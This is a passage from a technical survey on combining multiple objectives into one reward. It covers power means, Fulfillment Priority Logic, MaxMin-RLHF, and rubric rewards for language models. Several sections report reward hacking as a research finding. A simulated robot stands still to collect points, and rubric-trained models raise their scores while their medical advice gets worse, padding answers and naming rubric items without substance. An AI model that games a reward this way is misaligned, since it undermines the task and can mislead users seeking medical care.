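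*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares two policies. The one whose average return is 50% higher on both objectives has a scalarized return of zero in every episode. According to *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), the survey recommends scalarizing the expected returns (SER) when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate across episodes. It recommends taking the expectation of the scalarized returns (ESR) when the policy will run only a few times or its returns don't accumulate. For a chatbot, accumulation matters more than the number of runs, because even if it answers millions of people, a good answer to one doesn't repair a dangerous answer to another.

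Mertens and colleagues give an example for each method. A company that edits videos on its servers cares about average power use and average delay, so SER suits it. A patient who has a treatment once cares about the outcome of that treatment, so ESR is suitable. For car collisions, the step-by-step method is best, because many light bumps don't add up to one severe crash.

One task can also involve several timescales. Mertens and colleagues simulated a month of work for three employees of different skill who handle toxic substances. High doses are harmful within a day, and smaller ones add up over the month. The step-by-step method kept each employee on tasks that matched their skills. Before random variation, the most skilled employee received 17.5 units a day, below the daily threshold of 25, but 525 over the month, above the monthly threshold of 400. ESR rotated the employees and kept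 everyone near 400 for the month, but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. SER protected the two more skilled employees but exposed the third to far more of the substances.

Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-term safety scores, intending the product to work as an AND. The resulting policy exposed the third employee even more than SER did. They conclude that the work was too toxic for three people to do safely. The formula also made it easier to sacrifice one of them. It applied the AND only across timescales, and because each score was a sum over the employees, two safe employees could still make up for one in danger.

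El Mabsout and colleagues combine long-run fulfillments instead of the rewards at each step, so that a policy can briefly neglect one objective to do better overall. This is risky when an objective is mandatory. With γ at 0.99, a robot that collides with someone at the first step and never again has a long-run "no collisions" fulfillment of 0.99. A designer can prevent this by keeping the score at 0 from the collision to the end of the episode.

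### Objectives held by different groups

The objectives may also belong to different groups of people who want different things from the same model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training a language model for whichever group it serves worst. They learn a separate reward model for each group, and then look for the policy that maximizes

min over groups (average reward for the group) − penalty for moving away from the starting model.

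One way to train a model for several groups is to find the group with the lowest average reward in each round and update the model to serve that group better. This uses the minimum of the groups' averages, so a group can get some terrible answers as long as it gets enough good ones. Taking the minimum across groups for each answer instead would require every answer to suit all the groups, which may be impossible if one group wants brief answers and another wants long ones.

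Chakraborty and colleagues showed why a single reward model works badly for minorities. When two simulated groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Language models trained on similarly lopsided data beat the original model 55.1% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45.1% by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF achieved 57.5% and 60.0%. But its reward models were trained on equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which led to 56.0% and 52.0%. The tests used only 50 instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

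The rewards have no fixed zero, which is a problem here too. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the predictions about that group's choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. In their theoretical analysis, Chakraborty and colleagues define the *alignment gap* as the difference between the reward a group would get from a model trained for it alone and the reward it gets from the shared model. This avoids the problem because any constant added to the group's rewards cancels in the subtraction. Training to reduce the largest gap would therefore be better founded than training to raise the lowest reward, but it would require estimating the best reward each group could get.

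Small groups are also a problem because their reward models are trained on little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) varied the minority's share of the data in a movie-review task. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's score fell from 0.673 at a 20% share to 0.590 at 1%, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the true rewards. Taking the minimum directed training toward the group whose reward model was least accurate.

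Mukherjee and colleagues kept the minimum but had the reward models learn the groups' shared features from everyone's data. The minority's scores rose to 0.725 and 0.687. On math problems, their method did better when the minority's share was 10% or less, but worse at 15% and 20%. Pooling data seems to help mainly when a group has too little of its own. *MPO* (2025) raises the more practical objections that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

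Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, argue that using the minimum helps the worst-served group but harms the others too much. Their method gives every group some weight, and more to groups with a low running average score. A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. In tests on opinion surveys, this method improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28% compared with plain averaging, and overall results were better than under the minimum in most settings. The scores ranged from 0 to 1 and measured how closely a model's answers matched a group's predicted survey answers, so their levels were easier to compare than those of learned rewards.

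The minimum may have performed poorly partly because of when the rewards were combined. Srewa and colleagues combine the groups' rewards for each question during training, but they judge the results by the lowest group average. Taking the minimum for each question is a stricter target than raising the lowest average. Their own method sets its weights using running averages, so it is closer to the final measure.

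A single compromise may not be necessary if users can say what they want. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Their method concentrates training on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. This applies a worst-case rule across preferences, but each user's objectives are still combined in a weighted sum. In the paper's example, the 80/20 weights accompany a request for bomb-making instructions. If harmlessness is mandatory, users shouldn't be able to set its weight, and no setting should let helpfulness make up for a lack of it.

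## Requiring every objective: formulas and their effect on an optimizer

If harmlessness is mandatory, a larger weight in a sum won't protect it, because an answer that scores 0 for harmlessness still gets credit for being helpful. The designer needs a formula that returns 0 whenever any score is 0. Several formulas do this, but they treat partial failures differently:

| Rule | Formula | Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 | Ten scores of 0.9 |
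|---|---|---|---|
| Average, for comparison | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean | *n* / (1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ) | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | *x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Gate | the average if every score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The product falls as the list of objectives grows, even if the system meets each one equally well. Taking the *n*th root, which gives the geometric mean, fixes this. El Mabsout and colleagues point out that multiplying a score *x* by itself gives *x*², so 0.9 becomes 0.81, while the geometric mean leaves it at 0.9. However, listing an objective twice alongside others still gives it extra influence. Adding a second 0.3 to scores of 0.9 and 0.3 lowers the geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.43.

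The product and the geometric mean always rank two candidates the same way, but their averages over time can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy scores (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) the other half, and another always scores (0.6, 0.6). Maximizing the average product selects the riskier first policy (0.5 versus 0.36), while maximizing the average geometric mean selects the steady second policy (0.6 versus 0.5).

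A *gate* is a condition that must hold before other scores count at all. It is better suited to judging final results than to training. Robots with battery scores of 0.1 and 0.49 both get 0 from the gate in the table, so a learning system can't tell that the second is closer to success. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a gate to judge language models that modify drug molecules. A modification succeeded only if it improved every deficient property by a set margin and kept every other property within a set range. For training, the paper used smoother formulas, including the geometric mean.

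Most of these rules belong to one family, the *power mean*:

*M* = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The power mean is the average when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the minimum as *p* falls toward −∞. Lowering *p* never raises the result. If one score is 0, the power mean is 0 for every *p* at or below 0 (as a limit for negative *p*), but not for positive *p*. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give 0.25 when *p* = 0.5. Mandatory objectives therefore require *p* at or below 0.

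### How much each score counts

Training usually improves a policy in small steps, so it matters how much the aggregate rises when one score rises slightly. This is the score's *marginal weight*. To find it for the power mean, raise both sides of the formula to the power *p*, which gives *M*ᵖ = (*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ)/*n*. Differentiating with respect to *x*ᵢ gives

*p* *M*^(*p*−1) × ∂*M*/∂*x*ᵢ = (*p*/*n*) *x*ᵢ^(*p*−1),

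and therefore

∂*M*/∂*x*ᵢ = (1/*n*)(*x*ᵢ/*M*)^(*p*−1).

In *One Ring to Rule Them All*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression, but they use the power mean to combine changes in the probabilities of individual words or word fragments.

For the average, every marginal weight is 1/*n*. When *p* is below 1, scores below *M* get more than 1/*n* and scores above it get less. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and *p* = −1, *M* is 0.45. The stronger objective's weight is ½ × (0.9/0.45)⁻² = 0.125, and the weaker one's is ½ × (0.3/0.45)⁻² = 1.125, nine times as much. Because one score is three times the other, the ratio of their weights is 3^(1−*p*), which is 1 for the average, 3 for the geometric mean and 27 for *p* = −2. A hard minimum puts all the weight on the weaker objective, which can make training harder.

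Even with a ninefold weight on the weaker objective, an optimizer using the harmonic mean will give up 0.01 on it at these scores if that gains clearly more than 0.09 on the stronger one. A higher mean also doesn't guarantee that every objective has improved. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.8) raises the geometric mean from 0.5 to 0.57 and the harmonic mean from 0.5 to 0.53, even though the first score falls. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which uses a weighted geometric mean to train a system that ranks lists of items, gives the same warning.

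The power mean doesn't work for negative scores, which are common after standardization. For those, Gao and colleagues use a *smooth minimum*, −(1/*k*) log(e^(−*kx*₁) + … + e^(−*kx*ₙ)). Its marginal weights depend on the difference between scores instead of their ratio, so a score lower than another by *d* gets e^(*kd*) times the weight. They used *k* = 1 on standardized scores, so an objective one standard deviation behind another got about 2.7 times the other's weight, whereas a hard minimum would have given all the weight to the lowest score.

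A score of exactly 0 causes a different problem, because the geometric mean then stays at 0 however much the other scores improve. A robot that scores 0 on one objective early in training therefore learns nothing about the rest. To prevent this, *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) adds a small number to every score, and *OneTrans-GSR* replaces very low scores with a small positive minimum.

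Either fix weakens the requirement, and the effect grows with the number of objectives. With a floor of 0.01, scores of 1 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0.1, but nine scores of 1 and one of 0 have a geometric mean of 0.63. A design that fails one objective completely can therefore still get a fairly good overall score. The harmonic mean of the same ten scores is 0.09. A designer who uses a floor with the geometric mean should check mandatory objectives separately.

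### When objectives compete

El Mabsout and colleagues use a small model to study objectives that get in each other's way. The system chooses two levels of effort, *b*₀ and *b*₁, each between 0 and 1. Effort on one objective reduces the fulfillment of the other:

*f*₀ = *b*₀(1 − *a* *b*₁),
*f*₁ = *b*₁(1 − *a* *b*₀).

The number *a*, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the two objectives compete. With *a* = 0.8, full effort on both objectives gives only 0.2 on each.

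The sum of the two fulfillments is then *b*₀ + *b*₁ − 1.6*b*₀*b*₁. For any fixed *b*₁, the sum changes at a constant rate as *b*₀ rises, so it is highest with *b*₀ at one end of its range. The same is true of *b*₁, so there are only four combinations to check. The sum is 0 with no effort, 0.4 with full effort on both objectives, and 1 with full effort on one and none on the other. An optimizer that maximizes the sum will meet one objective completely and put no effort into the other.

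For the minimum-like rules, it helps to multiply the fulfillments and regroup:

*f*₀*f*₁ = *b*₀(1 − 0.8*b*₀) × *b*₁(1 − 0.8*b*₁).

Each factor now depends on only one effort level and is highest at 0.625, where it equals 0.3125. The geometric mean of the fulfillments therefore can't exceed 0.3125. Neither can the minimum or any power mean with negative *p*, since they never exceed the geometric mean. All of these equal 0.3125 when both efforts are 0.625, so this compromise maximizes them all.

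Changing the weights in the sum doesn't lead to the compromise. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise has a weighted sum of 0.3125, but full effort on the objective with the larger weight gives at least 0.5. Small steps don't lead there either. Under the plain sum, *b*₀ rises at a rate of 1 − 1.6*b*₁ and *b*₁ at a rate of 1 − 1.6*b*₀, so the gap between them grows at a rate of 1.6 times its size. A slight head start therefore determines which objective the system meets. This explains why the average behaved like an OR in the simulation by El Mabsout and colleagues.

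The sum is harmless when competition is weak. If *a* is below 0.5, full effort on both objectives maximizes both the sum and the minimum. At *a* = 0.4, for example, this gives each objective a fulfillment of 0.6. Alternating between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can also beat the compromise if success at one time makes up for failure at another, because it averages 0.5 on each objective instead of 0.3125.

Gao and colleagues expect objectives to compete strongly in drug design. They argue that the best achievable combinations of two molecular properties usually lie on a curve that bends inward, so maximizing their sum favors the ends, where one property is high and the other low. Their results with a 7-billion-parameter model fit this argument. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training on an average of the property scores lowered this to 24.2%, while training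 on their geometric mean raised it to 39.7%. The new molecules were also supposed to resemble the originals, but their similarity fell from 0.58 to 0.35 with the average, while it stayed at 0.58 with the geometric mean.

Mismatched units might explain part of the difference. Doubling one objective's scores for every candidate can change how the candidates rank by average but not by geometric mean, because doubling multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor. Gao and colleagues converted each property to a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, which raised success under the geometric mean to 48.9%, but they don't report testing the average on the converted scores. They also used a second training algorithm that standardizes the properties before combining them. With that algorithm, the average did even worse, at 9.5% success against 37.3% for the smooth minimum, so units are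 probably not the whole explanation.

### Fulfillment Priority Logic

El Mabsout and colleagues built *Fulfillment Priority Logic* (FPL) so that designers could write down what they want as a logical formula instead of tuning weights. The formula combines fulfillments using four operations:

| Operation | Value |
|---|---|
| *f* AND *g* | the power mean of *f* and *g*, with *p* at or below 0 |
| NOT *f* | 1 − *f* |
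| *f* OR *g* | NOT (NOT *f* AND NOT *g*) |
| *f* with priority offset *δ* | (*f* + *δ*) / (1 + *δ*), for *δ* from 0 to 1 |

The offset makes an objective less urgent by raising its low scores. With *δ* = 0.5, a score of 0 becomes 0.33, while a score of 1 stays at 1. If the AND is a geometric mean and only *f* has an offset, *f* and *g* have equal marginal weights when *g* = *f* + *δ*. With *f* at 0 and *δ* = 0.5, *g* has the larger weight until *g* reaches 0.5, and then *f* has the larger weight. FPL also allows negative offsets, but the published formula then divides by less than 1, so an offset of −0.5 would turn a score of 1 into 2, which is off the scale.

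One test was a simulated lunar lander. Its usual reward is a sum with many hand-chosen numbers, such as 10 points for each leg touching the ground and 100 for a safe landing. The FPL formula is an AND of five fulfillments: being near the landing pad, being very near it, having the legs on the ground, having landed, and saving fuel. The first has no offset, the next three have offsets of 0.1, and the last has an offset of 0.5. Training therefore focuses first on approaching the pad, then on landing, and finally on saving fuel.

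An objective with an offset is no longer strictly mandatory, although El Mabsout and colleagues write that the AND ensures the lander must eventually satisfy all five objectives. If "landed" scores 0 before its offset and the other four score 1, the aggregate is 0.62 under the geometric mean and 0.33 under the harmonic mean, the two means they used. Offsets are therefore better for objectives that can wait than for those whose failure should make the result worthless.

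Parentheses can also change priorities, although they make no difference to a series of ANDs in ordinary logic. Under the geometric mean, combining *f* AND *g* AND *h* all at once gives each objective an exponent of one third, while (*f* AND *g*) AND *h* gives *h* an exponent of one half and *f* and *g* one quarter each.

FPL also provides a lower bound on the worst score. Suppose the aggregate of *n* objectives is *y*. The worst score can be lowest when all the others are 1, because they then make up for as much as possible. Calling this lowest possible score *v*, we have *y*ᵖ = (*n* − 1 + *v*ᵖ)/*n*, and so

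*v* = (*n*(*y*ᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/*p*).

For the geometric mean, the corresponding bound is *yⁿ*. The guaranteed worst scores are:

| Rule | Two objectives, aggregate 0.9 | Two objectives, aggregate 0.5 | Five objectives, aggregate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.800 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mean | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.590 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.818 | 0.333 | 0.643 |
| Power mean, *p* = −2 | 0.825 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
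| Minimum | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The original paper gives an example that wrongly states that, with two objectives and *p* = −2, an aggregate of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.38 on each. By the paper's own formula, the guarantee is 0.825, and 0.378 is the guarantee for an aggregate of 0.5. El Mabsout and colleagues repeated the example in their later conference version. The mistake makes the guarantee look much weaker than it is. With two objectives and an aggregate of 0.9, even the average guarantees at least 0.8 on each, so the choice of rule matters more when the aggregate is low or there are many objectives.

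### Tests on robots

Before FPL, members of the same group tested the geometric mean on a racing drone. An earlier reward for the drone was a sum of five terms, with coefficients as large as a billion, and only one of dozens of controllers trained on it could fly the real drone. Mysore and colleagues replaced the sum with a geometric mean of three scores, for following commands, changing the motor signals smoothly and keeping thrust near the level needed to hover. In real flights, the average tracking error was 4.20 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for the best earlier controller, and the current fell from 22.87 to 5.86 amps. They also changed the controller's inputs and the maneuvers it practiced, so the new formula may not account for all of the improvement.

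El Mabsout and colleagues developed Balanced Policy Gradient, a training algorithm for FPL. It estimates the long-run fulfillment of each objective separately, combines the estimates with the FPL formula, and adjusts the policy to raise the result. They trained their policies on FPL formulas but used each task's original reward to compare the algorithm with others. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, Balanced Policy Gradient needed 27,400 steps to reach a reward of 2,000. CrossQ, a recent algorithm designed to learn from few steps, needed 66,600, and DDPG, the older algorithm they had extended, needed 154,400. In the lander task, Balanced Policy Gradient reached the target reward in 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ and 128,000 for DDPG.

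They also trained Hopper with their own algorithm but without FPL. The results after 48,000 steps, from 10 runs with different random seeds, were:

| Measure | With FPL | Without FPL |
|---|---|---|
| Original Hopper reward | 2288.80 | 750.35 |
| Score under the FPL formula | 0.625 | 0.194 |

The original reward gives the robot 1 point per step for staying upright, adds its forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. Without FPL, the robot often earned about 1,000 points by standing still. This is reward hacking, since the designers wanted it to hop forward. Under the FPL formula, standing still scored only 0.000038 because the formula required every part of the robot's body to move forward.

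This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AND. The FPL formula has scores for the speed of each body part and for low effort at each joint, but none for staying upright. Switching to FPL therefore also removed the term that rewarded standing still, and a sum without that term might have prevented the reward hacking too. The experiment is better evidence for the whole FPL specification than for its minimum-like aggregate.

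El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm learns quickly but ends up with lower performance after long training. It also does worse when it overestimates how well an objective is fulfilled, because it then gives that objective too little weight. In a Hopper test designed to provoke such errors, the average error was 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the estimates partly on fulfillments observed in earlier runs cut the error to 0.146 but added another setting to tune. They report only preliminary tests on three other simulated robots, in which the formula consistently produced forward movement.

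### Adding the logarithms of probabilities

The rewards of language models have no natural 0 or 1, so these means don't apply to them directly. Wang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of *p*ᵢ, the probability that people would prefer an answer to the reference on property *i*. They derive this method from a goal: the trained model should answer as the starting model would if it gave only answers that are good in every respect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer should then be proportional to

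(its probability under the starting model) × (the probability that it is good in every respect).

RLHF usually maximizes the average of some utility *u*, minus a penalty of *γ* times the model's distance from the starting model. The mathematically best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(*u*/*γ*).

With *γ* = 1, the two expressions match if *u* is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. Other values of *γ* only make the preference for good answers stronger or weaker. If judgments of the different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability that all the properties hold is the product of the *p*ᵢ, and so

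*u* = log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ.

Wang and colleagues use two answers to illustrate the difference from a raw sum. The first has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and the second 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw rewards amounts to multiplying the odds, and the answers tie because 9 × 9 and 0.818 × 99 both come to 81. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.4455 for the second. With *γ* = 1, training then favors the first by a factor of about 1.8. Odds have no upper limit, so an excellent score on one property can offset almost any weakness in the other. Multiplying probabilities limits this compensation because a probability can't exceed 1.

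The marginal weight of reward *i* under this method is 1 − *p*ᵢ. For the second answer, the weights are 0.55 and 0.01, so the weaker property gets 55 times the weight of the stronger one. But if an answer is far worse than both references, both weights are close to 1, and the method is almost a raw sum. An improvement in helpfulness can then make up for a loss of harmlessness.

The independence assumption matters more as the number of properties grows. Two properties with probabilities of 0.9 both hold with probability 0.81 if they are independent, but without that assumption the probability can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. For ten such properties, independence gives 0.35, but the true value can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The upper limit is the lowest of the individual probabilities and applies when all the failures coincide, in which case the minimum would be the right formula.

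In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a win only if a larger reward model, which they hadn't used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. They compared their method with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. Their method won more often, both in RLHF and when they sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. It also produced answers whose two scores were more similar, while the raw sum often favored answers with one high score and one low one.

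The advantage probably has two causes. Wang and colleagues credit the AND for the advantage when the model had changed little from its starting point, because there was little reward hacking then. As the model moved further from that point, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap grew much larger, which they attribute to reward hacking. The logarithm discourages reward hacking by adding little reward for raising scores that are already high. If one answer has a 0.99 chance of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 chance, training on the raw reward favors the better answer by a factor of about 10, but training on the logarithm favors it by a factor of only 1.01. In tests with a single objective, the raw rewards also led to more shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

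Both parts of the method were necessary in a test on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference's reward alone made no difference, because it changes the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally. Applying the logarithm with a fixed reference reward of 0 made the results worse. The method still requires tuning. When sampling answers, Wang and colleagues set both references at the starting model's median because equal weights had worked best for the raw sum. In RLHF, the raw sum had worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

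## Sums and joint requirements in training language models

The experiments with adding logarithms combined only two properties, helpfulness and harmlessness. The rubrics that developers now use to train language models can have dozens of criteria, usually with a weight for each. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example rubric with 32 criteria for a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The criteria include listing urgent warning signs (weight 10) and describing whiplash as a common injury (weight 7). A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, so developers can use reinforcement learning for tasks like medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

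Developers still have to turn the judge's verdicts into one reward, and Fan and colleagues note that they add or average them by default. An answer can therefore make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In several recent experiments, researchers changed this rule and kept the rest of the training the same or nearly the same.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

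The paper with the car accident example trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with rubrics, then scored their answers on two measures, each out of 100. *Coverage* is the score on rubrics specific to each test question, the kind of score that training tries to raise. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that practicing doctors wrote and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both. It agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as the average doctor did (0.62 versus 0.65 on a standard measure of agreement).

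Training on the weighted sum raised coverage in both models but lowered appropriateness. The 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

The 4B model's answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

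The sum gives each criterion a fixed reward however hard it is to meet, so correctly deciding that a patient needs emergency care can earn the same as reminding them to drink water. To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and had the judge score them again. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

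### Putting the same criteria in groups

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria. If *S*ₖ is 1 when everything in group *k* holds and 0 otherwise, and *W*ₖ is the total weight of the group's criteria, the reward is

(*W*₁*S*₁ + … + *W*ₖ*S*ₖ) / (*W*₁ + … + *W*ₖ).

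This is an AND within each group and a weighted average across groups. Suppose the answer meets criterion *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. Raising *p*ᵢ slightly then raises the expected reward at a rate of

(the group's share of the total weight) × (the product of the other probabilities in the group).

Suppose ten equally weighted criteria are split into two groups of five. One group has a hard criterion that the model meets 10% of the time and four easy ones that it meets 90% of the time. Under the plain sum, the score rises at a rate of 0.1 as the pass rate on any criterion improves. Under the grouped rule, the rate is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 0.33, for the hard criterion and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.04, for each easy one, so the model gains most from improving on the criterion it usually fails.

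The researchers tested two versions. One kept the text of every criterion and told the judge that all the criteria in a group must hold. The full method rewrote each group as a short paragraph and added a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. An example is delaying urgent care. Here are the 4B results, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

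| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Full ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
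| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and raised coverage. The pattern was similar for the 8B model, whose appropriateness was 29.5 under the sum and 45.8 under ProRubric.

Length doesn't explain the difference. Halving the limit on answer length made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. Better weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless tests, yet appropriateness stayed at about 25. They tried only one set of weights, but easier criteria can still outweigh a criterion with triple weight.

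The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, seemed to help more. With the penalty at its strongest, the sum gave 49.3 for appropriateness, but the model had changed little from the untrained one. At a quarter of that strength, the sum gave 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage, compared with 48.0 and 30.5 for ProRubric. At this lower strength, the penalty therefore protected appropriateness under ProRubric but did almost nothing for it under the sum.

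### Strictness isn't the whole explanation

The rest of the table suggests that rubrics don't need a strict AND. In one test, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which worked about as well as ProRubric. Scoring each group from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail did too. The researchers therefore don't claim that a strict AND is better. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

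In the grouped versions, the judge also read each group of criteria together and gave it one verdict, so there were no separate verdicts to multiply. Reading related criteria together may have helped as much as the logical rule.

Using a single group for the whole rubric is too strict. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each question, here eight, and rewards each according to how far it is above or below the set's average. If all eight fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that question. With a single group of criteria, 63–66% of the sets of answers had identical rewards. Fan and colleagues found a related problem with averages. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, and turning each score into one before averaging more than halved the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly, to 31.41%.

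Strict grouping can also make minor criteria mandatory while leaving important ones optional. ProRubric's rewrite of the car accident rubric has four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The first covers urgent care, and an answer that sends the patient to the hospital still fails it if it omits advice not to eat or drink. But an answer that fails only this group still gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%. If urgent care is mandatory, the whole reward should depend on passing its group.

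Better criteria can help too. Adding a criterion that the answer should stay in scope and suit the user raised the plain sum's appropriateness score from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the new criterion covers almost the same thing as the doctors' criteria. Combining it with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, more than either change did alone.

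Even that is below the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on good example answers did much better, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. The dataset's creators had chosen each example as the best of six by rubric score, so rubric scores may be useful for choosing among a few answers even when they are a poor target for long training. However, fine-tuning lowered the 4B model's score on a graduate-level science test by 5.1 points. When separate models were trained on medical, writing, dialogue and science rubrics, the science model gained 3.6 points under the sum.

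The harm also depends on the task. On a separate set of general criteria, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric raised the writing score more, by 24.3 points over the untrained model. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of a research topic, the sum did slightly better than ProRubric, scoring 62.9 versus 61.1 with the 4B models and 65.8 versus 64.9 with the 8B models. A sum is a reasonable measure when the goal is to list as many relevant methods as possible, because each additional correct item adds value.

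### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but some should count only if others are met. An answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false. It should lose points for leaving out a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *false credit propagation* for rewards and penalties that count even though their conditions aren't met.

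Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to mark which criteria depend on which, and then lowers the score of a criterion when its condition looks doubtful. If a criterion scores *p* and its condition scores *q*, the adjusted score is

*p* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)*λ*).

The number *λ* is the share of the score that remains if the condition fails completely. It is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. Suppose evidence use scores 0.9 and factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.45. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2), or about 0.50. A hard gate with a threshold above 0.45 would give 0.

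Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, changing only the aggregation, and averaged the results over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that the gates threw away valid partial credit when the judge made mistakes. In 300 human-labeled cases, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved for criteria whose conditions held, while GEAR kept 65%. A narrower gate, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), cancels the weighted sum only when an answer falls short on criteria marked essential.

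The dependencies also have to be correct. On the medical benchmark, connecting criteria at random gave 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Part of the benefit came from stating the dependencies explicitly. When Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the criterion and kept the plain sum, Qwen's average rose from 66.4 to 69.9, more than half of GEAR's improvement.

These benchmark scores measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness, so they may miss the kind of harm found in the medical study. The two studies' results on strict rules still conflict, since grouping criteria word for word also raised coverage. The results may differ because a judge who reads a whole group can weigh its parts together, while a hard gate depends on a single verdict that may be wrong.

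### Rewarding other qualities only if the answer is correct

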